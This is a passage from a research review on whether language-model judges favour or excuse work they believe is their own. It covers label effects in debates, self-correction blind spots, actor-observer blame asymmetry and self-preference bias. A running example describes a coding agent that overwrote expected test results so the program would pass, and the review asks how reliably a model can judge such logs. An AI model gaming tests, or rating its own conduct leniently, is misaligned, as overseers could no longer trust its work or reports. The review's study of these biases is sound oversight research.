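In debates between models, labels usually have the opposite effect. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates in which copies of one model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The usual prompt tells an agent which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer. When the two answers differed, the team measured how often the agent adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own, with and without these labels. They calculated the effect of the labels as:

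label effect = (adoption rate − keeping rate, with labels) − (adoption rate − keeping rate, without labels)

A positive value means that the labels shift the agent toward its peer's answer, and a negative value means that they shift it toward its own.

This design has a baseline for unbiased behavior, which Chae's lacks. The agents are copies of one model, so neither the agent's answer nor the peer's should be better on average, and an agent that ignores authorship should adopt the peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. The two rates were within 10 percentage points of each other in 5 of 20 model-test combinations with labels and in 17 without them. On medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the rates were 51% and 49%.

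The labels favored the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations. In Chae's experiment, by contrast, most judges marked down work credited to another model. The tasks may explain the difference. A debate prompt asks an agent to reconsider its answer in light of a peer's, which may trigger the same deference that models show to users who disagree with them. A judge that rates one selection at a time has no peer to defer to. Because the direction of the label's effect depends on the task, an evaluator can't correct for "another AI" by adding a fixed amount to the rating.

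Removing the labels also made the debaters' answer changes more accurate. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 32B switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64% less often than with labels, but corrected its own wrong answers only 15% less often. The advantage was in the same direction for most of the other models and tests.

### How large the rating effects are

The effects Khullar and Chae measured are similar in size, although Khullar found that a stated author hardly matters and Chae found a consistent bias. Because the scales differ, the table gives each shift as a share of the range from the lowest to the highest possible score. On a scale from 1 to 7, that range is 6 points, so a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of it.

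| Experiment | Labels compared | Shift in rating | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar, insecure patches | The model itself, another model, no author | Typically up to 0.5 of 10 points | Up to 5% |
| Chae, story constraints | "Your own selection", "another language model" | 0.43 of 6 points | 7% |
| Chae, research proposals (overall score) | The model itself, another model | 0.196 of 9 points | 2% |
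| Saraf, blog posts | Names of real models | Up to 12 of 100 points | Up to 12% |

The two teams reached different conclusions mainly because they used different baselines. Khullar and colleagues compared the 5% effect of a stated author with the much larger effect of placement, so it seemed small. Chae and colleagues tested whether the effect was zero, and with 4,800 ratings they could detect a small but consistent shift.

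The figures also measure slightly different things. Khullar reports a spread of 0.5 points without giving its direction, so the judges may not all have shifted the same way. In Chae's story experiment, all ten judges rated selections higher when the label said the work was their own than when it said the work was another model's. Khullar's results are therefore consistent with a small bias toward one's own work, but they don't demonstrate one.

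The task may also matter. An insecure patch contains a definite flaw, such as a database query that an attacker can manipulate, and a judge that finds the flaw can base its rating on it regardless of the stated author. Story constraints offer less to check, so a label has more room to influence the score. The label affected coherence less than originality, which fits this explanation. But it affected tellability about as little as coherence, even though tellability is largely a matter of taste. Khullar's judges were also older models, and neither team tested its labels on the other's material.

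The edited tests involve both kinds of question. The log shows whether the agent replaced the expected results, so a label should have little influence on the answer to that question. The label could have more influence on how serious the edits seem. On a scale from 0 to 10, a shift of 7% is 0.7 points. If an operator's threshold is 6, that shift could raise a log rated 5.5 above it but would leave one rated 2 well below.

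## Experiments on finding errors and assigning blame

Rating how serious the edited tests were is partly subjective, so labels and placement can influence the rating. Other experimenters ask a model to correct a mistake or decide what caused a failure. Corrections and some judgments about causes are either right or wrong, so these experiments can show whether a model judges better, not just differently, when the work appears to be somebody else's.

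### The same mistake in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical mistakes in the model's own reply and in the user's message. In the first version, the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's reply, including the mistake, and the model continues from there. In the second, the mistake follows the question in the user's message, and the model replies in a new turn. In the simplest item, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the mistaken answer is 3.

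There were three sets of items: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a reasoning error that GPT-4.1 had inserted into the solution, and 448 more complex problems whose solutions contained real errors by a language model. Tsui counted how often a model still reached the right final answer and defined the "self-correction blind spot" as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply / accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

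A value of 0 means placement makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from a mistake in its own reply. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the mistake was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57.2%. On the other two sets it was 32.8% and 34.4%, so the average across all three was 41.4%. The average for 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

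Because the measure is a ratio, a large blind spot can reflect a small difference in accuracy. On the complex problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89%, but its accuracy was 18% with the mistake in the user's message and 2% with it in its own reply. Results also varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the mistakes in its own reply, while Qwen3 14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

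### Prompting with "Wait"

The two versions differ in more than apparent authorship. A reply that ends with "The answer is 3" is already complete, so the model can stop, whereas it has to write something when the same words come from the user. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the speaker's role and the position in the conversation at the same time, and limits the conclusion to conversational role rather than authorship.

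Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's own reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 open models:

| Test set | Mistake in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" | Mistake in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School mathematics | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Complex problems | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

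The mistake is still in the model's own turn when "Wait" follows it, so these models can correct what looks like their own work without any reframing. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong. Every answer in these tests was wrong, so the tests did not measure how often the hint would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common sets of chat training data, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of the second type, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models that reason at length had small blind spots, and some had negative ones, meaning they did better when the mistake was in their own reply. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide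 to current reasoning models. The results also suggest that the older models lacked a habit of correcting themselves, which is a different problem from excusing their own work.

Placement still seems to matter by itself. Tsui measured the average difference between a model's hidden states for the two placements, then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model processed a mistake in its own reply. On the school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely moved the hidden state in this direction, so it probably works some other way.

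Chen and colleagues copied wrong claims from an agent's reasoning into other messages. They avoided the problem of the finished reply by telling the agent to check its reasoning in every version, including the one in which the claim appeared only there. Placement still had a large effect. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the wrong claims that appeared only in its own reasoning but 93% of those that also appeared in a user's message. As in Tsui's tests, reasoning models had less to gain. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1 caught every mistake wherever it appeared.

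Chen's team also tested how often Qwen2.5 72B accepted a false claim on arithmetic tasks it had already solved correctly. The model adopted the claim 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. An instruction to treat the supplied memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%. Someone who pastes an agent's log into a fresh conversation should therefore avoid vouching for its claims, so that the model checks statements such as "the old expected values were wrong".

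### A formal model of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the effect mathematically. They assume that each hidden state equals the previous one plus a smooth update, and that a small disturbance can grow only by a limited factor at each step. They then multiply the matrices that describe how a disturbance passes from one step to the next, and compute the product's spectral radius, ρ, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. This value indicates whether a disturbance would grow or fade if the product were applied repeatedly. They also assume that only one eigenvalue has this absolute value. Their theorem states that a blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1.

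The proof treats a model's own error as a disturbance in its hidden state and an outside error as ordinary text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are text in the prompt, so the theorem doesn't explain the difference Tsui measured.

The second theorem has a similar problem. Under this theorem, a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if its effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). When ρ is above 1, this threshold is negative, so any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge this, but their first theorem predicts a blind spot only when ρ is above 1. They reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, where no blind spot should exist.

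### Inserted mistakes and the model's own mistakes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mistakes that Tsui inserted, rather than mistakes the tested model made. A model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may have overlooked something it knows, or it may lack the knowledge to correct it. Tsui ruled out the second explanation by using mistakes that the model can correct in a user's message. However, this means the blind spot is not an estimate of how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use.

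To check the result on real mistakes, Tsui collected wrong answers by three small models and showed each model its own answers in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the material. Tsui calls this a lower bound on the share of mistakes that a model had the knowledge to catch, but it may be slightly too high, because a model sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without identifying the original error.

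Models can catch inserted mistakes more easily than natural ones, even when the two look alike. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to announce and correct mistakes inserted into multiplication and Sudoku solutions. They then tested each model on natural mistakes made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the inserted mistakes but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the inserted mistakes and 20% of the natural ones.

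The inserted mistakes were fairly realistic. In multiplication, the program that produced them could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural mistakes. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct inserted mistakes reliably, but that this ability did not carry over to the context-dependent mistakes that the models themselves tend to make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. In a related explanation, it hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer shallow errors, so the errors that remain are deep and hard to correct.

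Experiments that insert mistakes into a model's reply may also understate the effect of apparent authorship. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that some recent models can tell that text in their own turn came from elsewhere. A capable model that reads "1 + 1 = 3" in its own reply might well treat it as someone else's and correct it more readily than a mistake it had made itself.

Tsui's experiment is good evidence that placement can stop a model from using knowledge it has, but weak evidence about how many real faults re-presentation would reveal. The edited tests could differ from arithmetic, because an agent that overwrites expected results may easily recognize tampering when it reads about it. In that case, placement would matter more than knowledge.

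### Reviewing finished work in a fresh session

Song's *Cross-Context Review*, in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for planted errors in longer pieces of work, had four conditions in all. They separate the effect of a fresh session from the effects of looking twice and of knowing what the user had asked for. The model reviewed each of the 30 pieces three times per condition, for 360 reviews. The five errors in each piece were a false fact, a contradiction, a problem with the intended setting, a passage that readers could misunderstand and an important omission. The table gives averages per piece and leaves out the run that Song excluded:

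| Review | What the model could see | Problems reported | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original session, first review | The whole conversation | 5.6 | 1.4 | 27.1% |
| Original session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | The user's request and the work | 4.3 | 1.1 | 23.8% |
| Fresh session | The work alone | 4.5 | 1.4 | 28.6% |

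The second review in the original session controls for repetition. If a fresh session helped only by giving the model another look, a second review in the original session should have helped as much, but it found fewer planted errors than the first. Song interprets this as a sign that the earlier conversation makes another review less useful. However, a model that reviews the same work again may leave out problems it has already reported. The drop suggests that Song scored the second review's list alone, in which case any such omission would count as a miss.

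Differences in language and variation between runs also make the comparison uncertain. The material was in Korean, and the model reviewed it in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program may also have given English reviews too little credit because it compared keywords with a Korean answer key. The fresh session scored 37.2% in the first run, 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third, and it ranked first only in the first run.

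Adding the user's request to a fresh session lowered the score from 28.6% to 23.8%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). If the difference is real, it may be because knowing what the user wanted leads a model to read the work more charitably. But an evaluator judging an agent's conduct needs the request in the log, because it determines whether the agent was allowed to edit the tests.

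A follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), had other models review the same 30 pieces. A single review by GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than a fresh session with Claude, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair did not score significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the variety of reviewers. Still, a fresh session hides who did the work without giving the model any new knowledge, and the same model will tend to miss the same errors twice.

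The benefit of self-review also depends on the model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that asking a model to review its own draft had opposite effects for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. The paper's most plausible explanation is that one model checks its code more thoroughly than the other before presenting a draft, which leaves less for a review to fix.

### Who is to blame for an ambiguous failure?

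Everyone may agree on what happened but disagree about why. The programmer in the running example asked the agent to make the program pass its tests, and editing the tests literally satisfies that request. An observer might blame the agent for ignoring the request's obvious purpose, while the agent might blame the wording.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, tested whether a model's choice between such explanations depends on its role. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures, each with two plausible causes. In 100, an agent misunderstands a human user. In the other 100, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. For instance, one agent asks another to "clean up" some code, and the second removes imports and functions it considers unused.

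Each tested model judged every record twice, once with a system message attributing the actions to the model itself and once with a system message describing it as a reviewer of another agent's actions. The record stayed the same. Each time, the model chose between an internal cause, meaning the agent's own fault, and an external one, such as a vague request. The attribution is explicit, and the content is off-policy because the tested models had not taken the actions.

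In the table, the first number in each cell is for the 100 human-agent cases and the second for the 100 agent-agent cases:

| Model | Blamed the agent only as observer | Blamed the agent only as actor | Blamed the agent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 / 23 | 1 / 3 | 94 / 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 / 23 | 1 / 10 | 72 / 33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17 / 23 | 1 / 5 | 79 / 32 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 / 31 | 2 / 8 | 83 / 31 |
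| Qwen3 4B | 29 / 29 | 4 / 3 | 51 / 32 |
| QwQ 32B | 18 / 25 | 3 / 4 | 74 / 28 |

Every model excused the agent more often when told that it was the agent. Random guessing when unsure would not explain this, because it would have made the first two columns about equal. In the agent-agent cases, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent 65 times out of 100 as observer (42 + 23) but 45 times as actor (42 + 3).

Li and colleagues interpret GPT-5.1's 5% rate in the human-agent cases as a sign that more capable models have less of this bias. But GPT-5.1 blamed the agent from both viewpoints in 94% of those cases, which left almost no room for the two judgments to differ. In the agent-agent cases, where it divided the blame more evenly, its rate was 23%, the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. All six models blamed the agent much more often when the other party was a human user. They may have been deferring to users,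 or the agent may have been more at fault in those cases, since the records describe it missing what its user obviously wanted.

Khullar and colleagues found that stating an author had only a small effect on ratings. The effect here looks larger partly because the model must choose between two causes that seem about equally likely, so a small influence can reverse the verdict. Changing the model's role also changes more than authorship. In the human-agent cases, GPT-5.1 also wrote the system messages, one for a helpful assistant and one for a quality reviewer, and people expect a quality reviewer to look for faults whoever did the work. An experimenter could isolate authorship by telling the model that it is a reviewer in both versions and changing only whose work it reviews.

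These cases show that a model is inconsistent, but not which of its verdicts is correct. Suppose a model blames the request when it is the actor and blames the agent when it is the observer. It may be too lenient on itself as the actor, or it may overlook a real ambiguity as the observer. Because Li's team told GPT-5.1 to avoid a definite cause, neither answer counts as an error. An evaluator who always trusted the observer would be assuming that the harsher verdict is correct.

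### Failures with a known cause

To find out which verdicts are right, Li and colleagues built two datasets in which every failure has a definite cause. One uses FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, and the other uses Spider, a set of questions to be turned into database queries. A program looks up evidence, and an agent answers from what it finds. The cause of a failure is external if necessary evidence is missing, and internal if the evidence is sufficient but the answer is wrong. The datasets also include correct answers, so a judge that always finds fault will make mistakes.

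Li and colleagues argue that telling the judge to be objective usually fails because the assigned role has already shaped the model's reasoning, so an actor still produces defensive justifications. They add that making a model take the opposing view can lead it to overcorrect and blame itself without grounds. They make these arguments in the paper's introduction, and their experiments do not test a "be objective" instruction.

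Chen's experiments offer some indirect support. When asked to check its work, Qwen2.5 72B explicitly rejected the wrong claim 16.7% of the time if the claim appeared only in its own reasoning. General warnings that its earlier thoughts or arithmetic might be wrong lowered the rate to 3.3% and 0%, while an instruction to restate and verify each intermediate result raised it only to 23.3%. Putting a copy of the claim in a memory supplied by the system raised the rate to 70%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a general warning spreads the model's attention over every step instead of directing it to the faulty one. However, Pulipaka and colleagues sharply reduced sycophancy with a general instruction to put accuracy first.

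### Training from opposed roles to one verdict

Li's alternative is to train a model to start with the biased reaction and then check it. GPT-5.1 wrote the training examples, with access to the correct cause. Each example has three steps, which the team names after the philosophical scheme of thesis, antithesis and synthesis:

1. The model gives the reaction that its role suggests. A defensive actor complains about missing evidence, and a critical reviewer accuses the agent of incompetence.
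2. It checks that reaction against the evidence the agent received.
3. It names one cause and chooses an action, which is to search for more evidence, revise the answer or confirm it.

Every question has one example for each role, and both end with the same cause. Li's team first trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to imitate these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight responses to a question and training favors those with the highest rewards:

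reward = format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer

The verdicts of the two roles should converge even though no part of the reward directly compares them. The evidence supports only one cause, and the model is rewarded for naming it whichever role it started from.

The table shows how often each version of Qwen3 4B identified the cause correctly, and how often it blamed circumstances as actor but the agent as observer. The second measure is the "gap" in the table:

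| Version of Qwen3 4B | FinQA correct | FinQA gap | Spider correct | Spider gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with opposed roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to follow the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained on examples only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Full training | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |
| Full training without the reward for the cause | 65.5% | 16.8% | 56.3% | 27.2% |
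| Full training without the reward for the answer | 68.2% | 15.9% | 58.3% | 22.8% |

The three steps helped even without training. With full training, the small model scored well above the much larger QwQ 32B, which identified 54.9% of the causes on FinQA and 34.8% on Spider when prompted with opposed roles. But those prompts told the models to be defensive or critical, which introduced some of the bias that the training then removed. A prompt that only stated who had done the work would have been a fairer baseline.

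The trained model's 61.4% on Spider is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge that always gave the same answer could beat it. The agent's answer was correct in 672 of the 1,034 Spider test cases, so always answering "correct" would score 65% if the team scored all cases. If they scored only the 362 failures, always blaming the agent would score 77%. On FinQA, the best constant answer would score 42% on all cases or 64% on the failures, so the trained model's 71.2% shows that it used the evidence.

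On Spider, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to the improvement from imitating the examples. On FinQA, it reduced the gap from 12.4% to 5.4%. On both datasets, reinforcement learning without the reward for naming the right cause left a larger gap than imitation alone. Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding correct answers does not separate a model's reasoning from its role. That doesn't explain why the gap also grew when they dropped the reward for the answer but kept the one for the cause. Chance differences between training runs may account for part of these changes.

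Even after full training, changing the role changed the verdict in 12.4% of FinQA cases and 21.9% of Spider cases, counting changes in any direction. The training still carried over to new material. On the ambiguous agent-agent failures, the model trained on FinQA blamed the agent only when it was the observer in 11 of 100 cases, compared with 29 for the untrained Qwen3 4B. It also blamed the agent less often than the other models did in the human-agent cases. Because those cases have no correct answer, the lower rate could mean either that the model weighs the evidence more fairly or that it has become more prone to blame the user.

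## Whether models recognize and favor their own work without a label

A pasted log that names no author still shows the agent's wording and habits. If a model recognizes its own log and favors it, moving the log to a fresh conversation won't make the verdict impartial. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models judge short texts, such as summaries and answers to questions, without saying who wrote them.

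### The claim that recognition causes preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favor their own work because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

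The models also tended to rate their own summaries as better. The experimenters had no human ratings to check this against, but the models' preferences conflicted with each other. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. These add up to 130%, but they would add up to 100% if the two models agreed about quality. The total exceeded 100% for every pair of models in the experiment.

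To test whether recognizing their own summaries causes models to prefer them, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own. After 500 examples, both did so more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. Training a model to choose one of two texts could also make it choose that text whatever the question. The models' preferences before training were also often weak. GPT-3.5 reversed 58% of its choices when the summaries swapped places, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

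### Preference for predictable text

In a rival explanation, recognition plays no part. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that judges favor text they find predictable, which their own text usually is. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean more predictable text.

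The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. Some of this gap may not be self-preference, because people chose GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs. The rest probably included many close calls, on which a fair judge could easily disagree with them.

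Wataoka and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. Most of the six open models tended to choose the more predictable reply, and four did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the replies. This is what the predictability account implies, but the team couldn't get GPT-4's token probabilities, so they couldn't test the account on the model with the largest bias.

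### When the judge's own answer is better

A good model should often prefer its own answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check the answers, and looked at pairs with exactly one right answer. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer in mathematics, that answer was right 96.6% of the time.

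But when the same model's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because it seldom made such mistakes. Suppose its answer is the right one in 96 of 100 pairs and it chooses correctly in all of those. If it also chooses its own answer in three of the other four, 96 of its 99 votes for itself are justified. In general, stronger models were wrong less often but chose their own answers more often when they were wrong.

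### Self-preference or a hard question?

The 86% doesn't show that the model favors itself, because the questions it answers wrongly are also the ones it is likely to judge badly. It might have accepted the same mistake from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The competing, better answer stayed the same. They then calculated:

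excess preference = probability of voting for its own inferior answer − probability of voting for another model's inferior answer

They applied this control to the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and of Chen and Wei. The table shows some of the results:

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess preference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
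| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This figure matches a simple average of the percentage reductions in the 50 experiments that didn't use news summaries. Some reductions exceeded 100% because those judges favored the other model's inferior answer over their own. Counting them as 100% would lower the average to about 85%, so they barely affect the conclusion. But results varied widely between models. The small ones mostly had little or no excess preference, while several of the largest still had about 20 points of it on MMLU after the control.

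Roytburg and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 had any excess preference left for its own work on the news summaries, the task that gave rise to the idea that models favor their own work because they recognize it. Their result doesn't explain why training models to recognize their own work strengthened the preference, since they did not repeat that experiment.

They attribute most of the original effect to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. A judge could also be confident in a wrong answer. It would then favor that answer whoever wrote it, and the control would show no self-preference. That is the right result for a study of favoritism, but an evaluator who asks a model to review its own log would still get the wrong verdict.

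### Judging against definite criteria

Stronger evidence of self-preference in recent models comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They replaced overall ratings with yes-or-no questions that a program could check, such as whether a reply avoids commas or whether a piece of code passes a particular test. Twelve judges answered these questions about their own work and other models' work. For each judge, the team calculated:

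self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own failures / average rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS 120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. Qwen3 235B had a ratio of 0.8, so not every strong model favored itself. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of all tests, so its high ratio probably reflects a very low error rate on other models' code.

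Because strong models fail mainly on hard tests, the team also compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time on tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own program about 5 to 12 times as often as it passed the rival's, depending on the rival. The difficulty of the tests therefore can't be the whole explanation. The gap could still arise because GPT-5 misreads a problem the same way when it writes the program and when it judges it, while the rival's program fails for a reason that GPT-5 can see.

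The bias was smaller on other material. When the judges checked whether replies followed simple instructions, most ratios were only slightly above 1. The criteria for medical conversations were more subjective, and a majority of five judges supplied the reference verdicts. On these conversations, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4 points out of 100 relative to its scoring of other models. The two Llama judges had ratios below 1.

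Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and Wei's team found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first, but Roytburg's team found inconsistent effects after applying their control. Pombal and colleagues found that having GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason more didn't reduce self-preference on the simple instructions.

### Models that mark themselves down

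Some models are biased against their own work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. Two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10, and the team treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model made it both times.

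Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. These results resemble those of the unlabeled experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where the average effect was near zero but judges differed widely.

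However, Yang and colleagues' baseline probably doesn't remove a judge's general preference for certain styles, although they say it does. To calculate it, they took two equally good answers by other models, designated one of them and counted how often the judge chose it both times. Either answer can be the designated one, so this rate should be about half the rate at which the judge chooses the same answer both times, whatever styles it favors. If most judges favor LongCat's style, LongCat will probably favor it too, and the measure will count this as self-preference. Comparing each model's verdict on its own answers with other judges' verdicts on the same answers would have avoided the problem.

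The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest on itself in this study, but in Pombal's study it marked its own failing code as passing almost twice as often as it did unrelated models' failing code. An evaluator therefore can't apply a correction measured on chat answers to verdicts on an agent's conduct.

### Recognizing text or claiming good text

Recognition can cause self-preference only if models can recognize their own work. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models for this ability on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They varied whether the model saw one text or two, and whether the texts appeared in a user's message or in assistant turns.

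Models often claimed to have written whichever text they considered better. When they saw two texts, a model's accuracy at recognizing its own work correlated closely with how often it preferred that work. Accuracy was higher against weaker models and lower against stronger ones, and it sometimes fell below chance. A strong model can therefore appear to recognize its own writing by claiming the better text.

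To allow for this, the team estimated how accurate each model would be against a model with the same rating on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard:

| Presentation | Average accuracy | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Two texts in a user's message | 59.9% | 78.4% (Qwen3 80B) |
| One text in a user's message | 54.0% | 61.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Two texts in assistant turns | 59.8% | 79.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
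| One text in an assistant turn | 51.6% | 54.4% (Claude Opus 4.1) |

Guessing gives 50% in every row. Most models did better than that when shown two texts, so a tendency to claim the better text as their own doesn't fully explain the results. But equal leaderboard ratings don't guarantee that two particular texts are equally good, and the team did not control for length or correctness. Some of the accuracy above 50% may therefore not come from recognizing style.

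The tendency to claim good text also complicates a result from Pombal's team, who asked nine open models to identify their own outputs. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge claimed and 0.72 for those it didn't. This gap suggests that recognition drives the bias, but it could also arise because a judge that mistakes a failing program for a good one may both claim it and mark it as passing the tests. The same analysis suggests that predictability doesn't fully explain the bias, because the ratio on code was still 1.48 among the texts that the judges found most predictable.

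Training experiments give more direct evidence. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen3 30B's writing as its own. When it later ranked answers from many models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 places higher on average. Training it to recognize its own writing raised its own answers by up to 0.76 places. A model may therefore favor text because it believes it wrote it, even when that belief is false. But the effect was largest when the training prompts most resembled the ranking task, so the model may partly have learned to pick a certain style whenever it had to choose. In a smaller Llama model, training mostly had the opposite effect.

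### Rewriting the text to hide its author

Another way to test the role of recognition is to disguise the text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. The models then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong.

In the first rewrite, a separate model replaced two words in each judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognizing their explanations and chose their own wrong answers less often. Human raters found the two versions equally good, and the swaps affected judges much less when they assessed other models' answers, which suggests that the effect didn't come from harming the explanations. Rewriting code in a different style, without changing what it did, had a similar effect on two Llama models.

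Mahbub and Feng interpret this as evidence for recognition. The predictability account explains it about as well, because replacing a model's own word choices makes the text less predictable to that model in particular. The smaller judges may also have had little favoritism to remove. When Roytburg's team applied their control to this test, two 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges had no excess preference, and the larger Llama 4 Scout had an excess of 6.5 points.

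In the second, more extensive rewrite, each judge paraphrased the competing answer so that both explanations were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognized their own answers more often and favored their own wrong answers more, even though the paraphrasing should have removed any advantage from style. Without a difference in style, they apparently relied on which answer they agreed with.

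To compare the two influences, the team attached the judge's explanation to its competitor's answer and vice versa. The three larger models became more willing to choose the competitor's right answer when it came with an explanation they had written. Style therefore still affected their judgments, sometimes enough to outweigh their original choice. Disguising the text can reduce the influence of style, but not the judge's agreement with its own conclusions.

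### What this implies for an agent's transcript

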